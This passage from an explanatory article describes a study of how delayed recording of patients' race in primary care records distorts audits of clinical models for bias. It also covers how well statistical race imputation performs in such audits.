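All these methods assume that the auditor knows which group each patient belongs to. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) tested this using records from over 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 American states. The dataset keeps a dated entry for every change to a patient's file, including when race or ethnicity first appeared. Among the 5.3 million adults studied, all of whom eventually had their race recorded, it was recorded late for 73%, and for more than half the delay was at least 60 days.

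The patients with delays in having their race recorded visited more often than those without, at 0.93 visits a year compared with 0.50. They were also older, less healthy and more likely to be White. Some of the difference in visits may come from longer records, because the patients with delays entered the dataset more than a year earlier on average and the visit figures are averages over 2007 to 2023. Delays also varied with the record system a practice used and how it sent its data. The dates are when information reached the registry that holds the data, which may be later than when a patient gave it.

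An early audit therefore leaves out many of the frequent visitors. Gosciak and colleagues illustrated the effect with 1.8 million patients and their health outcomes in the first three months of 2018. Just after that period, race was available for only 59% of them. The researchers calculated how common several diagnoses and tests were in each racial group at that point, then again once race was known for everyone, using the same health data.

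The early figures were usually too low. For HbA1c tests, they were too low by 5.6 percentage points among Hispanic patients and 5.3 points among White patients. The errors partly cancelled out in comparisons between groups. The average error for HbA1c tests was 4.8 points in a group's own figure but 1.3 points in the gap between two groups.

An audit of sensitivity would be affected similarly. In the second example, the model flags 75% of ill frequent visitors and 20% of ill infrequent ones. Suppose race is available for 30% of frequent visitors and 60% of infrequent ones. Measured sensitivity would fall from 64% to 57% in group one and from 42% to 34% in group two. Both figures would be too low, but the gap between the groups would hardly change.

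The errors don't always cancel, particularly in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the gap in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients was almost zero in the early data but more than five points in the complete data. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. Gosciak and colleagues warn that providers could exploit delays to get a better audit result.

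Auditors sometimes estimate patients' race statistically when it is missing. The method Gosciak and colleagues tested uses a patient's first name, surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each group, then counts the patient partly in each group. It was much better at identifying Hispanic patients (AUROC 0.94) than American Indian and Alaska Native patients (0.68). It brought the figures for each group closer to the truth on average, but often overestimated the figures for minority groups. It clearly improved the estimated gaps between groups for only three of the six outcomes.

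The study's visit rates exclude the roughly 11% of patients who never had a usable record of race. These patients probably visit less than those whose race was recorded late, because each visit is another chance for staff to ask. If staff record a missing race at half of visits, it will still be missing for 50% of people after one visit but only 3% after five. Dropping everyone without a recorded race would then remove many of the people whose illnesses are least likely to be on record. An auditor can instead report the model's sensitivity for patients without a recorded race as a separate group, using the same chart reviews or blood tests as for everyone else, and repeat the audit as more patients' race becomes known.
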